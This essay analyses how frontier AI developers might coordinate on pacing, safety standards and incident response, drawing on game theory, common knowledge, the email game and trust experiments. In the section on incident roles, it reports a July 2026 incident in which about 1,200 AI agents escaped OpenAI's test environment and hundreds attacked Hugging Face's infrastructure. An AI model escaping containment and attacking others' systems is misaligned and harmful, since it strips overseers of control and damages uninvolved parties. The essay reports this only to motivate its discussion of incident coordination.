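# Common knowledge and verifiable disclosure in coordination among AI developers

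## What do AI developers need to coordinate on, and what stops them?

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. There are few of them, and they compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. Each may gain a lot by moving first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the possible advantages of being first to field a new technology: a larger market share, users who find it hard to switch, and early access to hardware, data and talent if these run short. It also says, though, that latecomers sometimes do better because they can build on the leader's research, and that companies would have less reason to hurry if moving first brought little benefit.

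The risks spread more widely than the gains. If one company's model causes a disaster, the harm reaches people who never bought the model and can reach rivals that took every precaution. Askell and colleagues describe how competition can lead companies to cut safety work under these conditions. One company spends less on safety to move faster, and its rivals, now expected to finish further behind, do the same to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems.

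This can happen even if none of them wants it. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

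### Speed, standards and incidents

Developers might coordinate on how fast they develop AI, on safety standards, or on how to respond to an incident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes the leading laboratories will agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

A speed limit requires a developer to give up some of what it competes for, while a safety standard may require less. The standard could specify the tests a model must pass before release, or the level of risk at which a company abandons a project. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that accept such a standard can still compete on everything else.

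Developers also need to coordinate on roles in an incident. A participant's role is what the others expect it to do (stop, notify, check, convene or respond) and when. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and that hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, according to the briefing. Such an incident raises questions that need quick answers: which systems to stop, whom to notify, who checks the repair, and whether rivals with similar systems should stop theirs too.

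These tasks may not be equally hard. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, adopting safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard setting with games in which the parties mainly need to make the same choice. How much information can help depends on whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, as the following example shows.

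### A worked example

In this model, developers A and B each choose once whether to hold back (limit the speed or risk of development) or race (go as fast as possible), without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below show how much each developer values the outcome, with A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

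A developer that races alone gets ahead but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt it too, so it values this outcome at 3 and mutual restraint at 4. The developer that held back gets 0 because it has fallen behind and still faces the risk.

This game has two equilibria, which are sets of choices from which neither developer gains by switching alone. If both hold back, a developer that switches to racing lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, a developer that stops lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Each developer therefore does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts.

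What A should do therefore depends on what A expects of B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B holds back. Then:

- holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* to A
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is worth more than racing when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. So if each developer puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent, both will race and get 2 each, even though both prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 4 each.

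If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Holding back would be worth more only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will hold back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party prefers to race whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Its only equilibrium is for both to race.

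In the assurance game, the obstacle is A's doubt about B, which information can remove. Evidence that raises A's confidence in B from 60 to 70 per cent is enough to change A's choice. The same evidence would not change A's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better for A at every level of confidence. Its advantage falls from 2 points when A has no confidence in B to 1 point when A is certain.

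Something has to change the payoffs instead. A fine or a liability rule could do this. The threat of punishment could too, if the developers will face each other again and B can respond to A's racing by racing later. Information still matters in that case, because B can't punish racing it doesn't detect, but information alone is no longer enough.

### Which game are developers in?

The two versions differ only in the payoff for racing alone, and writers on AI races disagree about that payoff. Most of them have had in mind a race between states, chiefly the United States and China, to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people at almost any task, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability.

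The coordination problem is commonly described as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that description to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning behind it but reject it. On that reasoning, if AGI lets whoever controls it dominate everyone else, racing alone is the best outcome (4 on their scale), followed by mutual restraint (3), mutual racing (2) and restraint against a racing rival (0). They argue that racing raises the risk of war, misuse and losing control of the technology, for the winner as well as the loser, and that the first to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest.

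Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude from similar dangers that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state would refrain from racing if it believed its rival would too. They distinguish commitment, which changes a party's payoffs, from verification, which shows each side that the other is complying without changing the payoffs. They argue that verification might supply only part of the assurance, because two states that had shown each other they were rational would know that neither had a reason to break the agreement. Its main use could be to establish initial trust, which would grow as the states kept to the treaty.

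Other writers make the answer depend on magnitudes. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries, one of which is bound to reach AGI first. The winner gets *A* and the loser *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

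(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game when the inequality runs the other way. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and the cautious country wins one time in four. The switch then comes at a shared cost of 2. A very high cost does not rule out racing in this model, though: one accelerating country is enough to bring the cost on, so its rival saves nothing by going slowly.

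*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, finds a similar crossover based on the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more, which would put them at or past the crossover on those assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks specifically at companies and compares two patterns, racing and pacing (deliberate slowing). It finds that only racing can last when risk is low, either can last when risk is intermediate, and only pacing can last when risk is high.

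The two sides may be playing different games. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the leader would rather pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that the incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. In their model, the incentives depend on how much harm each side believes a loss of control would bring, so a change of opinion can change the game.

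Some accounts fit neither table. In *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Loupia (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says laboratories already have strong incentives of their own to fix unsafe models. If he is right, each developer will hold back as much as safety requires regardless of what the others do, and they have little to coordinate on.

In a single round of the experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option earn 2 points each, against 1 each for two safe players, so racing leaves both better off. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race, where two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Playing safe is better for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.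 A company that judges itself by quarterly results could miss a dilemma that is clear over several years.

These results follow from assumed payoffs and do not establish which payoffs real developers have. It is also unclear how far the arguments about states apply to companies. A company that races alone wins customers and perhaps a lasting technical lead, which is less than military supremacy, so its payoff from racing alone should be lower than a state's. But a company bears only part of the harm its products do, which should raise that payoff. The assurance game seems a reasonable working assumption for developers that take the shared risk seriously, but some developers may not.

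### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, all three of them at OpenAI at the time, gave an early statement of the problem for AI companies. They start from a table like the one above and ask what would make a company more willing to hold back. They arrive at five factors:

1. High trust: the company is more confident that the others will hold back.
2. Shared upside: it sets a higher value on everyone's holding back (4 in the example).
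3. Low exposure: it expects to lose less by holding back alone (0 in the example).
4. Low advantage: it expects to gain less by racing alone (3 in the example).
5. Shared downside: it expects a worse result if everyone races (2 in the example).

Trust here is the probability *p*. The other four factors are payoffs, which set the threshold that *p* has to reach. In the example, moving any one of the four by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Regulation and liability can lower it by making it less profitable to race alone. A close contest between the leaders raises it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if mutual restraint is much better than mutual racing, the threshold is low, so verification of a treaty can be good enough even when it is far from perfect.

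Askell and colleagues add that trust and payoffs affect each other. If a company credibly shows it is likely to hold back, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and a visible loss of trust spreads the same way. That makes openness about intentions and actions valuable in itself. They admit that their table is crude, because companies can invest more or less in safety, they may neglect it without meaning to, and an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken it.

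### What developers would have to know about each other

A's estimate of *p* depends on whether B is trustworthy and on what B expects A to do. A trustworthy developer is one that will hold back if it expects the others to. A developer with the payoffs of the assurance game is trustworthy in this sense, but one that values racing alone at 5 is not, unless it fears later punishment. Even a trustworthy B will race if its confidence that A will hold back is below 2/3, so A has to estimate B's confidence in A, and B likewise has to estimate A's confidence in B.

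A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, even if they don't know that the others know it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each developer's private tests show that a new training method is dangerous, the danger is mutual knowledge. It becomes common knowledge if the developers present their results in one room, with all of them listening. Abraham and colleagues hold that states with good reason to cooperate will succeed only if they can establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments.

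A developer's promise to hold back is cheap talk if the developer can make it without giving anything up and nobody can check it. A developer that means to race has a motive to make the same promise, since its payoff is 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. Talking can also be legally risky. Holland & Knight warn that US antitrust law may treat an agreement to slow development as a pact among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Huamani reports that four paying subscribers make that accusation in a lawsuit over the September endorsements, though they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

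A developer acting alone can still give its rivals stronger assurance than a promise through verifiable disclosure, which means releasing information that the receiver, or someone the receiver trusts, can check is true. For example, it could release safety test results that an outside assessor can reproduce, or records of computing use that an auditor can inspect.

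## Why is it not enough that every developer knows?

If developers A and B have each found the same danger in private tests, they may still race, because neither knows what the other found. Even if A learns what B found, it may wonder whether B knows what A found. Resolving that doubt leaves a similar one about what each knows of the other's knowledge, and so on. If the danger is common knowledge, none of these doubts remain.

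### From conventions to a formal definition

The philosopher David Lewis first studied common knowledge in 1969, to explain conventions (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, *Common knowledge revisited*, 1996). A green light works as a signal because drivers know what it means and rely on other drivers to know it too. A driver who knew the rule but doubted that others did would have to slow down at every green light.

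Aumann (1976) formalized common knowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree*. For each person, he groups together the possible states of the world that the person cannot tell apart. The person knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the true state.

For example, suppose that A alone can discover whether a risk is serious. If it is, A sends B one message, which may go astray. There are three possible states:

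1. The risk is minor, and A sends nothing.
2. The risk is serious, and the message goes astray.
3. The risk is serious, and the message arrives.

A risk is minor in state 1 and serious in states 2 and 3. Developer A cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and developer B cannot tell state 1 from state 2. If the true state is 3, both developers know the risk is serious. But A does not know that B knows, because A cannot rule out state 2, where B could not rule out state 1. In Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every state that can be reached from the true one by any number of steps, each leading to a state that A or B cannot tell apart from the last. Two steps lead from state 3 to state 1, where the risk is minor, so it is not common knowledge that the risk is serious.

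Aumann proved that this definition is equivalent to the more familiar one, which builds up in levels from what everyone knows. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these levels in a hierarchy. At the first level everyone knows the fact, and at the second everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge requires every level. Distributed knowledge is weaker than the first level, because the group's members would know the fact only if they pooled what they know. For example, one developer may know that a rival's model used a certain method, and another may know that the method is dangerous, without anyone having put the two facts together.

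A group can reach common knowledge without establishing each level of "everyone knows that everyone knows" in turn. Aumann notes that if two people are present at an event and see each other there, the event becomes common knowledge at once. Halpern and Moses state the general rule that if an event cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened, then it is common knowledge whenever it happens. Anything that everyone can infer from the event is then common knowledge too.

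A public event can change what people do even if it tells them nothing new about the world. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes at once.

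Without the announcement, she could not have reasoned this way. For all she knew, her forehead was clean and Bob had no idea that anyone was muddy, so she would have learned nothing from his "no". Halpern and Moses add that it would not have helped if the father had told each child privately.

Aumann used his definition to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities and their estimates of an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. The estimates can still differ if each person only knows the other's.

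### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Developers usually have to rely on messages rather than meeting in person. In the coordinated attack problem, a standard puzzle in computer science, two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

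General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A could acknowledge the confirmation, but then A wouldn't know whether the acknowledgment arrived. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure that it was delivered.

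No cleverer plan avoids this problem. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone under the plan, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest. A plan with no messages also fails, because the generals would have no agreement to attack.

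Halpern and Moses show that this is a problem of common knowledge. They prove that under any plan that ensures neither general attacks alone, an attack is common knowledge when it happens. They also prove that when any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Some facts can still be common knowledge, such as the time on a clock that everyone can see. But the generals' agreement cannot, so they never attack under any such plan.

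The generals require certainty, whereas a developer in the assurance game only needs to think there is more than a 2/3 chance that its rival will hold back. A few confirmations might seem enough to reach that threshold.

### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that it may not be enough for every developer to know that the risk is serious. The game can be played with the payoffs of the AI example. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be minor or serious. If it is minor, racing alone is worth 5, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is serious, racing alone is worth 3, and they are in the assurance game.

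Only A learns whether the risk is serious. If it is, A's computer automatically emails B's, B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. If *e* is 0.05, the computers send 20 messages on average. Each developer then looks at how many messages it has received and decides whether to hold back.

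The reasoning starts with a developer that has heard nothing and spreads from there:

1. B has received no message. Either the risk is minor or A's first message went astray. With *e* at 0.05, the chance that the risk is serious is 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent, so B races.
2. A knows that the risk is serious but has had no reply. Either its message went astray, which had probability *e*, or the message arrived and B's reply went astray, which had probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that A's own message went astray is therefore *e*/(*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*), which simplifies to 1/(2 − *e*). This is always above one half, and is 51.3 per cent in the example. In that case B has heard nothing and races. A can expect restraint with a probability of at most 48.7 per cent, which is below 2/3, so A races.
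3. B has received A's first message and replied, but has heard nothing more. By the same calculation, B's reply went astray with a probability of 51.3 per cent, which would leave A in the position of step 2, where A races. So B races too.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. After 20 or 200 messages, both developers race, even though each knows the risk is serious and knows that the other knows. A more reliable connection does not help, because as *e* approaches zero, the chance that a developer's own last message was lost falls towards one half but never below it. If A had instead announced the risk with B in the room, they could both have held back, since mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the assurance game.

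This result holds only if a developer must be at least 50 per cent confident that others will hold back before it will do so itself. If racing alone were worth 2 and mutual racing were worth 1, a developer would hold back at any confidence above 1/3. A, which is 48.7 per cent confident in step 2, would then be willing to hold back, and racing would spread no further. Liability rules and other measures that make racing less attractive can therefore also make developers less vulnerable to imperfect communication.

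Endless confirmations cause much of the failure to coordinate in the email game. Suppose instead that A sends a single message and both developers know that B will not reply. B's silence then gives A no reason for concern, and A still believes there is a 95 per cent chance that the message arrived. That is enough for A to hold back, and if B gets the message, B can expect A to hold back. When the risk is serious, both hold back 95 per cent of the time. In the email game, by contrast, each developer waits for a reply that eventually fails to come. Developers would do better to agree in advance which message is the last.

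The AI industry has more than two developers, and they may meet in different groups. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the email game, finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. It can also fail when the timing of messages is more realistic. If developers need common knowledge, a series of meetings between some of them is a poor substitute for one that all of them attend.

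### Common p-belief

If developers cannot achieve strict common knowledge, they need something weaker that still lets them act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes several weaker notions as more plausible models of what people know in such cases. The most useful here is common *p*-belief, from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). It has the same levels as common knowledge but replaces knowing with a minimum confidence, *p*. If *p* is 0.9, everyone is at least 90 per cent sure of the fact, at least 90 per cent sure that the others are that sure, and so on.

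Nobody can check infinitely many levels one by one, but Monderer and Samet found a shortcut, which Morris (1999) sets out in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened and with probability at least *p* that the fact in question is true. The fact is then common *p*-belief whenever the event happens.

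Suppose a safety institute publishes a notice only when a risk is serious, and two developers, A and B, each read it with probability 0.95, independently of each other. When both have read it, each is certain that the risk is serious and gives a 95 per cent chance that the other has read the notice. Each therefore believes with probability 0.95 that both have read it, so the seriousness of the risk is common 0.95-belief.

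Confidence stays just as high at every level, because the beliefs all concern the same event, and anyone who has seen their part of it gives it the same high probability. It does not shrink from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.95 and so on.

A developer that has read the notice can now expect restraint with probability 0.95, provided that every reader holds back. Holding back is worth 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, and racing is worth 2 + 0.95 = 2.95. So readers hold back, and a developer that missed the notice races because it thinks the risk is probably minor. When the risk is serious, this has three possible results:

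| Who reads the notice | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90.25% | Both hold back |
| Only one | 9.5% | One holds back alone |
| Neither | 0.25% | Both race |

Nearly one time in ten, then, one of the developers ends up with the worst payoff. Developers who read the notice accept that risk because mutual restraint is much more likely. They would still hold back if the notice were less reliable, as long as each developer had more than a 2/3 chance of reading it. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result by adding to Rubinstein's game a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Coordination becomes possible if the chance of a message failing is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

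More private information can weaken common belief. Morris gives an example in which an event is very likely, say 99 per cent, and two people have no further information about it, so the event is common 0.99-belief. He then gives each person private information that narrows the possibilities to pairs of states. The pairs overlap, so that one person cannot tell state 1 from state 2 and the other cannot tell state 2 from state 3. The message counts in the email game overlap in the same way. Although each person now knows more, the event is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more.

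The collapse does not happen when the threshold is below one half. A bound that Morris quotes from earlier work implies that the 99 per cent event would still be common 0.4-belief at least 97 per cent of the time. This is why the outcome of the email game also depends on whether the developers' threshold is above or below one half.

For developers that need more than one half, private calls and partial briefings therefore don't always help create common belief. They help if they make everyone think it highly probable that the others have the same information, but they can do harm if each developer has to guess how much its rival knows.

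### Does everyone have to learn it at the same moment?

Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when no message is lost. Fagin and colleagues consider a message from Alice to Bob that is certain to arrive within some short time ε. If the message does not say when Alice sent it, she has to wait until ε has passed before she knows that Bob has it. Another ε must pass before Bob knows that she knows this, and each further level of knowledge takes another ε, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond.

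If Alice writes the sending time on the message, and she and the recipient use the same clock, the problem disappears. Suppose she sends it at noon and delivery takes at most an hour. At one o'clock, both know the message must have arrived, and both know the other knows. This gives developers a reason to date a notice and state when everyone may assume it has been read.

No two clocks agree perfectly, though, and no two people hear an announcement at the same instant. Taken strictly, this would mean that practically nothing becomes common knowledge. Yet people do make agreements and follow conventions. Halpern and Moses raised this paradox, and Fagin and colleagues offer two ways out of it.

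One way to get common knowledge is to measure time more coarsely. In a model that measures time in minutes rather than milliseconds, everyone in a room hears an announcement at the same time, so it becomes common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues accept the coarser model if the parties could meet the same requirements in the finer one. In the muddy children puzzle, it doesn't matter if one child hears the father a few milliseconds after the other, because each still gives the right answers. It would matter if the children had to speak at exactly the same instant.

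The other solution is to require less exact coordination. Two parties may only need to act within some interval of each other, or to be sure that if one acts, the other eventually will. Each requires its own weaker form of common knowledge, which parties can often reach in practice. If the generals' messages always arrived within an hour, and an hour's gap between the attacks did no harm, General A could send the order and attack immediately, and General B could attack when the order arrived.

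In a slowdown that lasts for months, it hardly matters if one developer starts a day after another. An incident may call for everyone to stop within hours, which leaves less room for slow messages. Looser timing helps only if messages are late but sure to arrive. If they may never arrive, Fagin and colleagues note, the generals in the coordinated attack problem cannot guarantee that they will attack even within an agreed interval of each other.

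### Small private doubts about the payoffs

So far, each developer has been unsure what the other knows about a risk that is either minor or serious. They may also differ slightly in how serious they think the risk is. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this kind of uncertainty in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small error of its own.

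Suppose the danger of racing, *d*, lowers the payoff from racing in both columns of the table. Racing alone is then worth 5 − *d* and racing together 4 − *d*. Holding back is still worth 4 if the other developer holds back and 0 if it races. When *d* is 2, these are the payoffs of the assurance game above. Whatever its rival does, a developer does better to race if *d* is below 1 and to hold back if *d* is above 4. Between 1 and 4, each developer wants to match the other, so if they had common knowledge of *d*, either mutual restraint or mutual racing could be an equilibrium.

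Now suppose that each developer estimates *d* with a very small private error. A developer whose estimate is just above 1 knows that its rival's may be just below 1, in which case the rival will certainly race. That risk is enough to make the developer race too. A developer with a slightly higher estimate has to allow for a rival like that one, so racing spreads to higher estimates. Restraint spreads from 4 to lower estimates in the same way.

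A developer switches from racing to holding back at the estimate of *d* where it is indifferent between them. A developer with exactly that estimate thinks its rival's is as likely to be higher as lower, so it expects the rival to hold back with a probability of one half. Holding back is then worth 2, and racing is worth the average of 5 − *d* and 4 − *d*, which is 4.5 − *d*. These are equal when *d* is 2.5, so developers race below that level and hold back above it.

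At a danger of 2, then, both developers race and get 2 each, even if their errors are tiny and both know that mutual restraint would give them 4. Each needs to be 2/3 confident that the other will hold back, but small private doubts mean that neither can count on more than 1/2. If the danger rose to 3, the confidence needed would fall to 1/3, and both would hold back.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied global games to currency crises and other cases with many players. They found that public information can restore multiple equilibria if it is precise enough relative to the players' private information. A widely trusted public assessment of *d* could therefore make mutual restraint possible at a danger of 2, but it would not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing would also be an equilibrium.

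In all the models, developers can fail to coordinate even if each knows almost everything that matters. But the models all assume that developers reason through a long chain of steps and expect their rivals to do the same.

### How people behave in experiments

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli and colleagues tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from private or shared knowledge. Participants played traders who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or with a partner for a higher one, which they earned only if both chose to work together. Some participants learned of the higher profit privately. Others learned of it from a messenger who also told them something about what their partner knew, which gave them shared knowledge to a limited depth. The rest heard it over a loudspeaker, together with their partner.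 More people chose to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other conditions.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) review such experiments in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* and report that people also find it hard to tell different depths of shared knowledge apart. They add that in the market experiment, attempts to coordinate did not follow the payoffs in the way standard theory predicts.

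Bolander and colleagues then tested whether people mistake shared knowledge for common knowledge. In their experiment, two coworkers arrive at work 10 minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and must choose between the canteen and the office. They do best if they meet in the canteen, but nobody may go there at 9:00 or later. Meeting in the office is almost as good. If they choose differently, both receive a heavy penalty.

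Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the other person came at 8:40 or will come at 9:00, when the canteen is forbidden, so going to the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both will be in time, but the other person may arrive at 8:50 and worry that the first will come at 9:00. The same doubt affects arrivals at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. Each earlier arrival time adds a level of shared knowledge but never produces common knowledge. The only plan that never risks a mismatch is for both always to go to the office.

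Of the study's 802 participants, 680 played online for up to 10 rounds, and 122 students played up to 30 rounds without real money. Each online player had a $10 bonus that shrank with every penalty. A mismatch could cost as much as $9.21 in one round. Two online players who always went to the office, and said they were certain of each other's choices, would have kept $9.80 each.

They kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 online pairs finished all 10 rounds with any money left. About 90 per cent of the people who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When both people arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time, but almost half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 failed to coordinate. Repeated losses did little to change this. When asked afterwards about an arrival at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would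 be common knowledge that both were in time, although some may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that no arrival time makes the canteen safe.

The participants had some reason not to always go to the office, since doing so pays only if the other person does it too, and they had no chance to agree on it. Most of them seem to have expected others to stop reasoning after a step or two, and at early arrival times they were usually right. They lost their money near 9:00, where a single step of doubt could affect the outcome. Developers may have a similar problem if one of them has only borderline evidence of a risk, even if the others are sure.

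The payoffs also differ. A mismatch in the canteen game hurts both players, but if one developer races while its rival holds back, the racer still gets 3 and the rival gets 0. Developers therefore have more reason than the participants to fear being the only one to cooperate, and may be less willing to accept one or two confirmations as enough.

### Do companies reason many levels deep?

Bolander and colleagues cite evidence that adults can reliably follow up to about four levels of beliefs about beliefs, but the email game assumes that both players can follow as many levels as the messages create. Dulleck (2007), in *The E-mail game revisited*, models players who reason less thoroughly. He takes up Morris's suggestion that a realistic model should predict much the same behaviour under many levels of knowledge as under common knowledge.

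A company may reason further than the participants in these experiments, because it can employ game theorists and lawyers and spend weeks on a decision worth billions. But its directors still have to be persuaded by the argument and believe that the rival's directors were persuaded too. A board seems unlikely to race because of a doubt at the twentieth level. Doubts at the first two or three levels are more realistic. The board may doubt that the rival has seen the evidence, that the rival takes it seriously, or that the rival thinks its competitors do.

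Developers can even do better by reasoning less. Suppose each developer in the email game holds back once it has received one message. If the risk is serious and *e* is 0.05, both hold back 90.25 per cent of the time, B holds back alone 4.75 per cent of the time, and both race otherwise. A gets about 3.85 on average and B about 3.7, compared with 2 each if they always race. But if B receives A's first message and then no confirmation of its own reply, A has probably not received that reply and will race. B needs to think only one step ahead to notice this, and will then race too.

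## How much must developers trust one another before holding back pays?

Developers can have the same public information about a danger and still not know how a rival will act on it. A developer is either trustworthy, meaning that racing alone is worth 3 to it, or untrustworthy, meaning that racing alone is worth 5. Each developer knows its own type but can only estimate its rival's. Developer A's trust in developer B is the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy.

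If every trustworthy developer holds back, A's trust in B is also the chance that B holds back, so A holds back only if that trust exceeds 2/3. With trust of 0.8, holding back is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to A and racing is worth 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, so A holds back. With trust of 0.6, A races. Two trustworthy developers can therefore both race because each thinks the other might be untrustworthy.

### Trusting and being trusted

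Trust of 0.8 can also be too little if each developer underestimates how much the other trusts it. Suppose A and B trust each other at 0.8, but each thinks the other's trust is only 0.5. A expects B to race even if B is trustworthy, because 0.5 is below the 2/3 threshold. A therefore races, and B races for the same reason.

A smaller doubt can have the same effect. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B trusts A enough to hold back. If B's trust in A is independent of B's type, A expects restraint with probability 0.8*q*, which exceeds 2/3 only when *q* is above 83 per cent. If A trusted B at 0.95, *q* would only have to exceed 70 per cent, so the more A trusts B, the less certain A needs to be that B trusts A. B has the same doubts about A, so the developers' trustworthiness has to be common *p*-belief.

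Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that such doubts can prevent cooperation even when each country is certain that both are trustworthy. In their model, two countries are in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much military technology favours the attacker. Each country estimates this with a tiny error. A country with a high enough estimate is certain that both are trustworthy. With a higher one, it is also certain that the other country is certain of this, and so on. Yet neither country ever cooperates, however high or precise its estimate.

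Carlsson and van Damme's global games, which use similar private errors, allow some cooperation because holding back is best at extreme levels of danger whatever the rival does. Acharya and Ramsay's model has no such extreme, so the fear of defection can spread to every estimate. In their leading example, it does so if a country must be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself, as developers must be in the running example. They treat the endless chain of doubts as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how rivals see them, which is more plausible than a literal reading.

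In their model, trustworthiness also depends on circumstances. A country that would return cooperation under one military technology would exploit it under another. Similarly, a developer that values racing alone at 3 today might value it at 5 after discovering a method that promises a lasting lead. A rival that trusted it last year has to ask whether the payoff from racing alone has changed since then.

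### Signals that an imitator would not copy

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. A developer that had no intention of pausing could say the same. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) uses signaling theory to argue that a declared commitment signals good intentions only if companies that make such declarations reliably behave differently from those that don't.

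Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. In a security dilemma, states that mean each other no harm end up in conflict because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Offensive realists hold that this uncertainty never lifts, so states have to assume the worst, but Andrew Kydd disagrees. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) found that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. They do this through costly signals, acts that an untrustworthy party would find too risky to imitate. His 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, applies this to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from Europe in a series of steps that an expansionist leader would not have taken.

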